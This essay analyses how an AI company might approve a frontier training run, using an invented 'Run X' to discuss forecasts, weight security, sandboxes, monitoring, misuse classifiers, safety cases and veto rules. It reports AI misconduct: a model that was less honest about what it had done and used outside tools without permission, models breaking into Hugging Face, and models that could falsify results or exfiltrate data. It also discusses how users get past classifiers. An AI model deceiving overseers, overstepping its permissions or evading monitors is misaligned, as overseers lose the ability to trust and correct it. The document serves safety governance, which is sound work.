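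If the first safety document is due at the start of the RL phase, the company will write it after putting 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP into a base model that it badly wants to use. OpenAI's later proposal for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity is stricter. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Perplexity improves mainly during pretraining, so a rule like this would have to apply then.

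### Internal safeguards, due on 1 September

OpenAI, which reviews a model's safety before internal use and again before release, relies on four layers of protection: the model's alignment, sandboxes, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. During research, much of the protection comes from the sandbox. Once staff start using the model, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家. The sandbox then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment, blocking and live monitoring, and watches especially for models that get around restrictions or send sensitive data where it shouldn't go.

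Some of these protections don't depend on the new model. In February, the company can give a tester or the previous model exactly the permissions the new model will have in September, and have either one try to send a harmless file marked as secret to an outside address. If the file gets out and no alarm sounds, the company has six months to fix the fault.

There is good evidence, however, that a company can't infer the new model's alignment from the last model's. When OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to put the same base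 model through more RL, which suggests that it blamed the training done after the base model. If that is right, even tests on Run X's base model in June would be little help in predicting how the finished model will behave in September.

Internal safeguards also have to protect against misuse by staff. Transformer points out that researchers often work with versions of a model that lack the public version's guardrails, and a malicious employee could use one to mount an attack. The model could also do harm in its ordinary work. Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, and a model in that position could falsify results or quietly steer researchers in the wrong direction. Monitors that look for stolen data would miss this, so the company needs people, or a separate trusted model, to check important code changes.

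The Run X plan leaves no time between the end of the RL phase and the first day of internal use. The company could test a late RL checkpoint in August, but the final weeks of training might change the model's behaviour. A better option is to open access gradually, as Anthropic did when it limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. Run X's company could promise in February that only 50 testers will have access on 1 September and that everyone else will wait for the results.

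### Deployment safeguards, due on 1 November

The main protection against public misuse is usually a classifier, a separate and smaller model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A classifier reused from a company's previous model could fall short for several reasons.

A classifier's mistakes become more serious when the model it guards is more capable. Suppose the classifier lets through one dangerous request in 100. A user who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, assuming the attempts are independent. The company might accept that if the previous model's answers were only slightly more useful than a textbook, but not if Run X's model can produce a complete, working plan. Cutting the chance to 1% would require a classifier that misses only one dangerous request in 10,000, so the same classifier would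 now miss 100 times too many.

Dangerous requests may also look different from the examples used to train the classifier, most of which come from earlier models. A user may have had to ask an old model for each step of an attack, which gave the classifier several chances to detect it, while a stronger model can plan the steps itself after one vague request. The stronger model may also understand oddly phrased requests that the smaller classifier can't. Engineers can make the classifier stricter, but then it blocks more legitimate users, such as security staff testing their own company's systems.

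Anthropic ran into this problem in the autumn of 2026. Amodei wrote that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", CyberScoop reported. The standard he described rises with a model's ability, so a classifier that meets it for one model may fall short for a more capable one. The pause did not stop every launch, as Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its most capable ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

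The process worked in the sense that the company held the models back rather than release them with weak classifiers. But a finished model stays inside the company until its filters are ready, and it may be in daily use there, so the internal safeguards have to hold for longer than planned.

In February, Run X's reviewers can test the current classifier but not the November one. They can pay experts to attack it and measure how much it misses. They can also have specialists write the kinds of answers that a much stronger model might give and see whether the classifier catches them. The results show how much the classifier must improve, and the reviewers can compare that with the number of people working on it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run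 its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The reviewers should not believe Run X's company if it promises a classifier 100 times better and has assigned four engineers to it.

### Attaching a test to each promise

The reviewers turn the company's promises into tests with dates. The dates here are invented, like the rest of Run X.

| Test by | Test | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
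| 1 April | the previous model, without its refusals, attacks the new sandboxes | engineers repair them and repeat the attack |
| 9 June | monitors run live and staff complete a timed shutdown drill | testers give no checkpoint any tools |
| 22 June | a checkpoint from day 113 attacks the sandboxes | the RL phase does not start on 29 June |
| 1 September | the finished model does no worse on alignment tests than the previous one | access stays limited to the 50 testers |
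| 15 September | the classifier meets a miss rate fixed in February | the company delays the release |

The classifier test comes two weeks after the model is finished, which is as early as reasonably possible and leaves 47 days for repairs. By the last week of October the company would already have announced the launch, so a test then would mostly help it decide whether to cancel.

A failure on 22 June would be the hardest result to act on, because 200,000 chips would sit idle a week later. The company can make that easier by lining up other work for the chips in advance, such as smaller experiments or running its existing models for customers. Then the engineers who have to report the failure won't also have to report that the whole cluster is about to go idle.

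## Writing, challenging and signing the case

By mid-February, the Run X reviewers have a forecast, know that the weight security upgrade will finish three months late, and have a list of dated tests for the other safeguards. Someone now has to use this material to argue that the run is safe enough to start, and someone else should try to show that the argument is wrong before anyone signs.

### Claim, argument and evidence

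OpenAI wants a safety case, or something close to one, for every frontier RL run. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "no criminal gang can copy the weights". The writers then present evidence, such as test results, and explain why it supports the claim.

Writers tend to leave out the argument that links their evidence to their claim. Suppose hired attackers spent six weeks trying to steal Run X's weights and failed. The writers still have to explain why a gang with a year to try would also fail, and why the cluster the attackers tested is the same as the one that will hold the weights in May. Once those steps are written down, a sceptic can challenge one of them instead of arguing about whether the company is generally careful.

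The UK's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and carmakers and health services now use them too (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Under the definition the paper quotes, a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". So a case for a model that answers questions in a chat window doesn't cover the same model when it has tools and a network connection.

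*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts design and training as development. A company can therefore write a case before the model exists, although much of the evidence will be forecasts.

### A case for starting Run X

The main claim for Run X might be that "the company can train this model between 1 March and 1 September 2027 without an unacceptable risk of severe harm." The writers have to define two vague terms, "severe harm" and "unacceptable". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For "unacceptable", the company can reuse the rule from its forecast and refuse any run with more than a 10% chance of crossing a threshold without the matching protections.

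| Supporting claim | Evidence in mid-February | How much rests on forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model will stay below every threshold that the company is not preparing for | trial runs, trends, tests of the previous model | all of it |
| Nobody will steal weights that are dangerous to lose | red team report, list of people who can copy the files, progress of the SL4 upgrade | the upgrade's finishing date and the abilities of future thieves |
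| The model will not harm outsiders during the RL phase | design of the sandboxes, a timed shutdown drill with the previous model | whether a stronger model will find another way out |
| The company will notice if any of this is wrong, and stop | dates of checkpoint tests, names of the people who can halt the run | whether those people will do it |

All four supporting claims have to be true. If the writers are 95% sure of each one and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. That chance could be as high as 95% if errors tend to occur together, and it can't be lower than 80% however the errors are related. A signer who has just read four confident chapters may not notice that, if the claims are independent, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one is false.

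The claim about theft already fails, because Run X needs SL4 by 1 July and won't have it until 1 October. The writers have to change the plan or concede that the case doesn't hold, since careful wording can't fix the delay.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case and left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that most writers on AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, and argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, by contrast, a plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the test flights are only one part of the case.

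They want an AI safety case to cover early decisions too. A company might change how it pretrains a model to limit the model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, or consider the risks of a new architecture that performs better but leaves the model's reasoning hidden. Run X's company has to make these decisions before 1 March, so the criticism is also a good argument for approval reviews.

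Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate phases, such as the "pretraining safety case" that Hilton and colleagues proposed, because decisions in one phase affect the others. With four reviews, Run X's company could easily end up with four unconnected documents. If it decides in February not to filter out texts about dangerous viruses, for example, the classifier will have more to catch in November, and a team that starts a new document in the autumn may not know why. It would be better to write one case and revise it at each review.

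A badly written case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Missing arguments are a warning sign. Feakins and colleagues found that one published AI example gave no argument connecting its evidence to its claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack.

Some people defend lighter versions. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework Feakins and colleagues criticise, deliberately focused on deployment and said that others could adapt their work to decisions about continuing training. OpenAI says the "emergent complexity" at each new level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. That reasonably excuses a rough forecast, but starting the document early and spelling out the arguments require no new science, and Run X's company could do both.

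Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they oppose turning safety cases into hard standards. They argue that a case should stay flexible and fit its context, but when a team is arguing for its own run, flexibility mostly helps the team. This is another reason for Run X's company to fix its forecasting method and cut-off in advance.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the whole approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. His worry is reasonable, because someone whose job is to show a run is safe will tend to find reasons to think so. Feakins and colleagues reply that people who write proper cases collect evidence about risks throughout development.

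Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point is a strong reason for an AI company not to have someone argue that its system is dangerous, and OpenAI has included a similar step in its procedure.

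### OpenAI's procedure

The second part of OpenAI's September guidelines deals with who writes, challenges and approves the documentation for an RL run. According to a Chinese report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the steps are:

1. The training team writes the safety case before a frontier RL run starts or continues.
2. Another person writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
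3. The training team answers the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
6. The senior leaders in charge of the run answer for the case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

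OpenAI said it was already putting these recommendations into practice and expected to revise them. In thezvi's outline of the guidelines, the dissent is also called a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people assume that a plan has failed and work out why.

Run X's company uses the same steps for pretraining. In this example, with invented dates, the team finishes the case on 18 January, the dissent is due on 1 February and the answer on 8 February, and the signers decide on 15 February. The dissenter's best target is the 1 January test that the whole cyber forecast starts from, since an error there could matter more than anything else in the calculation. To answer that challenge, the team has to test the old model again, which takes about a week.

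A training lead allowed to choose the dissenter will probably pick a friendly colleague with no time, so at Run X's company the head of safety chooses someone from outside the project and frees them from other work for two weeks. The dissenter gets the forecasters' calculations as well as the finished document. The signers receive the dissent exactly as the dissenter wrote it, because a team that could edit it might answer the easy objections and drop the rest.

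None of the three veto holders OpenAI named is in charge of security. That may be tolerable for an RL run, but weight security is the most urgent problem at the start of pretraining, and the head of safety may know little about it. Run X's company therefore adds its head of security as a fourth signer.

Performance reviews could give leaders a reason to read a case properly, since they would have to answer for a weak one. But if incidents lower a leader's rating, the leader has a reason to classify them as something else, and the same review probably rewards launching models on time. The company should therefore give credit for reporting problems early, including problems that delay a run.

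According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI also wants companies to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. Run X's case should list the models that wrote the run's training data. If the company discovers in April that one of them was misaligned, it will know which part of the case is in doubt.

### Who decides at other companies

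OpenAI's usual procedure gives less power to any single reviewer. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company, reviews reports on a model's abilities and makes recommendations before deployment. Company leaders then make the final decision, with board oversight. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the Safety and Security Committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to stop a release.

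*All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, under which committees such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. A model must exist before it can reach a threshold, so this approval can't cover the decision to start pretraining. Anthropic's 2025 arrangements sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. In an early edition of its comparison of company policies, METR found that all three policies it examined expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

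The choice between these designs depends partly on how often reviewers make mistakes. Suppose signers judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a case and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound one. These figures are invented.

| Rule | Flawed runs stopped | Sound runs stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person decides | 60% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 3% |
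| Any one of three can veto | 94% | 27% |

Majority voting rarely delays a sound run, but it lets through more than a third of flawed ones. Individual vetoes stop nearly all flawed runs but delay about a quarter of sound ones. If one run in five is flawed, vetoes do less harm when starting a flawed run is more than 3.4 times as bad as delaying a sound one. The 10% rule in Run X's forecast implies a ratio of ten for a similar pair of mistakes, so a company that uses that rule should prefer vetoes.

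thezvi would ideally add the board and members of technical staff to the veto holders, to avoid concentrating the power at one level of management. But six signers like these would stop 47% of sound runs, and impatient engineers would soon look for a way round them.

Vetoes lose much of their value if the signers don't judge independently. If all three read the same summary and work for the same boss, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and their combined chance of catching one will fall to about the 60% that one person would have alone.

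A chief executive who decides on others' advice can weigh safety against the company's other goals, and is clearly responsible for the decision. But the chief executive has probably also promised investors a new model by a certain date, which creates pressure to approve the run. Run X's company lets its chief executive refuse a run that the signers have approved, but only the board can overrule a signer's veto.

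Banks have a similar problem with risky loans, and many have a chief risk officer who doesn't report to the people doing the lending. OpenAI moved in the other direction in July 2026, when it merged safety and research under one vice-president who reports to the chief research officer, as the newsletter aidatumpoint reported in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Working closely together has benefits, since safety staff who sit with researchers hear about new methods sooner. But if this arrangement still held in September, all three named veto holders probably worked on the research side of the company.

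OpenAI once had a more distinct risk function, the Preparedness team, which it set up in December 2023 to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. By April 2025 the team's second head had left the post. A spokesperson told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that OpenAI had brought all governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread preparedness work across several teams. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

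Critics see this as a retreat. In an August 2026 post on the team's end, the blogger Goryachev blamed commercial pressure as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. His blog is weak evidence of the company's motives. The effect on reviews is easier to judge, because someone has to produce the forecasts that a committee reviews. If the forecasters are spread across several teams and have other work, there may be no one free to start when a review opens six months before a run.

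### Signers who want the run to start

The most obvious way sign-off can fail is that the signers are also responsible for the schedule. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report. The employees said no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster".

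The account comes from the employees and messages the newspaper saw. If it is accurate, the warning reached the right people but made no difference because they had a launch date to meet. A formal dissent would at least have required a written answer, and citing the launch date looks much worse in a document the board can read.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has since left the company, doubts that rules are enough. He argued that frontier companies need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and time-consuming planning, as People Matters reported in *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had done both in the preceding months. But those pauses came after models had caused trouble,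 and Robinson was asking for planning that would prevent it.

Sign-off can also fail when reviewers depend on the team under review for information. The training team knows the most about the run, writes the case and decides which results to put in it. Unless the dissenter can see the raw results, he can only check whether the case is internally consistent. Outside reviewers have the same problem. In September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. In October, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot assessment, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

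### The October dismissals

A dissenter also has to believe that writing an honest dissent is safe. Within days of publishing its guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of the three had set their messages with the outside researcher to disappear. A week later the company fired all three. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a note, which Financial Express published in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant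 breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns.

In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they had acted outside the mandates of their jobs. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. Balesni, who had been working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within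 minutes.

Mint reported that all three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has named the type of offence without saying what information was involved, and the detailed account comes from the researchers, who are describing their own conduct. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but cautious people also use them for ordinary conversations. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* includes a recent post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The post is some evidence that the company had tolerated open criticism, though his former colleagues may now be warier of voicing it.

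The two sides' most obvious disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the policies that applied in August, since a rule about who can talk to METR needn't reveal anything about model design. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, treated the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. That conclusion is too strong if OpenAI's account is true, but the dismissals discourage dissent either way. An employee who can't tell what the three did wrong will avoid anything similar, including frank conversations with outside experts.

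Run X's company tries to prevent this by appointing the dissenter in writing and listing which outsiders the dissenter may consult, and on what topics. The company can't dismiss a dissenter within a year of the dissent unless the board's safety committee agrees first. It can still fire a dissenter for leaking secrets, but it has to show the evidence to people who aren't trying to meet a launch date.

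### What outside evaluators can see

On 12 September Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators wider access, which the dismissed researchers describe as a commitment to ongoing, employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the company. thezvi reports that, depending on the task, these evaluators can see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers responsible.

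Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs of models secretly working against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These are fairly good terms, because readers will at least learn that something is missing.

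METR can set its own priorities within the RL run it is assessing, but OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests. It gets the company's safety case documentation but can't publicly share its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers on monitoring and debugging training runs. It will also publish some findings, but thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

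thezvi welcomed the agreements and said they fell well short of Altman's promise, because they are short pilots without access to Slack and with limits on whom the evaluators can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also reported that the three dismissed researchers saw the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that it and five other companies signed in September.

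Anthropic has gone further, giving METR's staff what it calls "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal systems, Mint reported. But Anthropic told its own employees not to share certain information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. That is a serious limitation for an approval review. One risk that Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider before development starts is a new architecture that hides a model's reasoning, and evaluators can't warn managers about it without seeing the architecture.

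## Making the decision and reopening it

On 15 February 2027, the four people who can veto Run X have the safety case, the dissent and the training team's answer. The team has retested the old model, as the dissenter wanted, and found that it can complete tasks of about the same length as it could on 1 January. The chance of crossing the cyber threshold therefore stays at 11%. The weight security upgrade is still three months late.

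### Possible outcomes

| Outcome | When it fits |
| --- | --- |
| Go | every protection due before the next review already works, and someone outside the project has tested it |
| Go with conditions | the missing protections are due later, and the company can test each one before its deadline |
| Smaller run | the full run might cross a threshold the company can't prepare for, and a smaller one clearly wouldn't |
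| Pretraining now, RL phase held | weight security is ready but the sandboxes or monitors aren't |
| Delay | a protection will miss its deadline, but the company knows roughly when it will be ready |
| No | nobody can name a date, or the design of the run is the problem |

A plain go will be rare, because the company can't finish most safeguards until the model exists.

The case for a smaller run comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which notes that companies have few protections against the worst risks, so in practice the main thing they can vary is how capable the model is. Shrinking Run X wouldn't help much. Its chance of crossing is 10.6% before rounding, so a slight cut might bring it below the company's 10% cut-off without making anyone noticeably safer. Lowering the chance to 1% would require the median forecast to fall from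 2.0 doublings to about 1.1, and the company doesn't know how much less compute that would take. Small runs are more useful for gathering evidence. While OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold in August 2026, the company trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its safeguards, Help Net Security reported.

Starting Run X's pretraining now and holding the RL phase would not finish the model any sooner than starting pretraining on 1 June. If pretraining starts on 1 March, the company has a base model on 29 June and waits until 1 October for the upgrade. If it starts on 1 June, pretraining ends on 29 September and the RL phase can still begin on 1 October. The chips would have a three-month gap either way. The early start would only mean that a complete base model is kept in SL3 storage all summer, which would be reasonable for a company that badly wanted to test the base model early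 or whose weights were already secure.

Unlike a refusal, a delay states what would end it. Companies find it hard to say what would lead to a refusal. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how the company would discover this.

### Writing a condition

A condition of approval needs an owner, a date, a test and a consequence if it isn't met. "Strengthen security before the RL phase" is a bad condition because it doesn't define what would count as failing.

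The owner should be one person with the staff and budget to do the work, and somebody else should judge the result. The deadline has to leave time for repairs. The test must be possible to fail, which usually means it needs a numerical measure. Campos and colleagues suggest counting how often people get past misuse filters. For the security of model weights, they accept security levels instead of a number, provided that outsiders audit them.

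The consequence should take effect unless somebody shows that the company has met the condition, so a test that nobody has done should count as failed. Otherwise a busy manager can keep the training run going by postponing the test.

Amodei promised to extend Anthropic's delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January, but no test for satisfactory progress has been made public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides what satisfactory means. The company may have stricter conditions internally, but outsiders can't tell.

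### Fixed thresholds and explicit weighing

The Run X company's rule leaves the signers no discretion. The 11% chance is above the cut-off, so the company needs SL4 by 1 July but won't have it by then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies commit in their policies to pausing in this situation. A rule like this is hard to argue with at the last minute, and an outsider can check whether the company followed it.

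A fixed threshold also has clear faults. It leads to opposite decisions at 9.9% and 10.6%, though no forecaster can tell them apart, and to the same decision whether a delay costs a million dollars or ten billion.

The alternative starts from a risk tolerance, the most risk that society will accept. Campos and colleagues want to express it as probability times severity over a period of time. They cite the US aviation regulator, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. One of their examples for AI is a far looser limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance. Until that happens, they want companies to state their own and justify any large departure from other industries' norms, for instance with a detailed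 cost-benefit analysis. In early 2025 they found that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance.

They then turn the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for ability and one for protection. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs SL3 to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the company can't provide that protection, development stops until it can. So a company can arrive at a fixed threshold by weighing risks in advance, when nobody is waiting to use the chips.

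Suppose there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) that somebody steals Run X's weights between July and October. The chance that a thief gets a model beyond the cyber threshold is then 10.6% × 5%, or about 0.5% over three months, which is about 2% a year. If every such theft did more than $500 million in damage, the risk would be twice the tolerance in that example.

The 5% is the weak point because nobody can measure it. Campos and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to quantify how abilities translate into risks. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects companies under pressure to rely on unprincipled judgements and carry on "with a stamp of approval". Lifland (2026), his colleague at the AI Futures Project, a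 forecasting group, thinks contested judgement calls are hard to avoid for now, but still wants governments to have the power to block runs (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

If Westover is right about the pressure, the company should decide by the rule and use the calculation to check whether the rule is sensible. If a calculation could overturn the rule in February, anyone who wanted to start on 1 March would only have to argue that the chance of theft is 1%.

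### The cost of three months

A delay from 1 March to 1 June lasts 92 days. If a chip costs $2 an hour, an idle cluster of 200,000 chips costs $9.6 million a day, or about $880 million in total. If other work fills 80% of that time, the delay costs about $180 million.

The delay is worth it if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

chance of crossing × chance of theft × harm > cost of delay

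Dividing the cost by the two chances gives the harm at which the delay breaks even.

| | Other work fills 80% of the time | Chips idle throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the delay | $180 million | $880 million |
| Break-even harm, 11% chance of crossing | $33 billion | $167 billion |
| Break-even harm, 27% chance of crossing | $13 billion | $66 billion |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, but not every theft would do that much damage. Suppose that one theft in four caused $300 billion in damage and the others caused none. The average would be $75 billion. At an 11% chance of crossing, the delay would then be worth its cost only if the company found other work for most of its chips. At a 27% chance, it would be worth its cost whether or not the company did so.

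The $2 price is low by late-2026 standards. Each of Run X's chips does about as much computing as an Nvidia H100, and an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the break-even harm with an 11% chance of crossing rises to between $46 billion and $229 billion. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, but a company would need fewer of them. S&P Global Energy, which publishes price assessments, says comparable capacity is hard to price because providers and contracts differ.

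High rental prices don't necessarily make a delay more expensive, because they are also a sign of demand for the chips. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (Asianet Newsable) reports that rental prices rose 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200 during 2026. In that market, a company with three months' notice should be able to keep its cluster busy. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) speculated that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later training anyway. If a company did this, its delay would cost almost nothing.

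### What the calculation leaves out

The company pays for its idle chips, but hospitals, banks and their customers would bear most of the harm if a thief misused the model. If the company bore 2% of the harm (an invented share) and counted only that, the most favourable break-even figure at an 11% chance would rise from $33 billion to about $1.7 trillion, and the company would start on 1 March. The signers therefore have to count everyone's losses, and the company has to tell them so in writing, because their usual job is to protect the company.

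The company also loses more than the chip bill, since customers get the model three months late. If the model would have brought in an extra $500 million a month, the delay costs at least $1.7 billion, and the break-even harm passes $300 billion. But much of that money would go to rivals selling something similar, so it isn't all a loss to society. Investors' reactions are a poor guide to the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining a share index that day, so index funds had to buy it.

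The formula also assumes that SL4 would reduce the chance of theft to zero. If it cut the chance from 5% to 1%, the harm needed to justify the delay would be a quarter higher. But the formula ignores the damage a thief could do with a model that falls just short of the threshold, and counting that damage would lower the harm needed.

Competition from rivals is the hardest thing to account for. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that every week a company holds back, its competitors can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a rival with SL3 security trained a similar model in March, a thief could steal that model instead, and the Run X company's delay would prevent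 less harm than the formula estimates. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said its September 2026 pause hurt it competitively and called for common standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage.

The lost ground may be smaller than it sounds. Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while research continues pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is a rough guide at best, since it comes from a model of future AI research that he thinks slightly underestimates the effect. He means the estimate as a criticism because he wants AI development to slow down, but it is mildly good news for Run X, which is being delayed to finish the locks.

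### The decision on Run X

The signers delay the start to 1 June 2027 and attach conditions. The delay closes the gap, but the RL phase would begin on 1 October, the same day the company would finish the upgrade, leaving no time to test it. The signers therefore move the RL phase to 8 October and have an outside team attack each part of the upgrade over the summer as the engineers complete it, then the whole system in the first week of October.

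| Condition | Owner | Date | Test | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The design has not changed since February | head of pretraining | 15 May | an engineer from another team compares the training code with the plan | the forecasters redo the forecast before the start |
| The upgrade is on schedule | head of the upgrade | 20 May | an auditor checks that every item due is working | the start moves back by as long as the upgrade has slipped |
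| Limits on outgoing data work | head of networks | 25 May | an engineer tries to send a large harmless file out of the cluster | the run does not start |
| The upgrade is finished | head of the upgrade | 8 October | the outside team tries to copy the weights | the RL phase waits and the base model moves to the small restricted cluster |

The sandbox attack planned for 1 April keeps its date. The later tests of the other safeguards move back with the run.

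The condition about the design exists because waiting can make the model more dangerous. The 11% forecast uses a trend that depends on the date. A model that kept up with the trend until December would be about 2.8 doublings beyond the January test instead of 2.0, and its chance of crossing would be about 40%. The forecast should stay close to 11% if the engineers leave the design alone, but they will have three months to think of improvements, each of which will look harmless.

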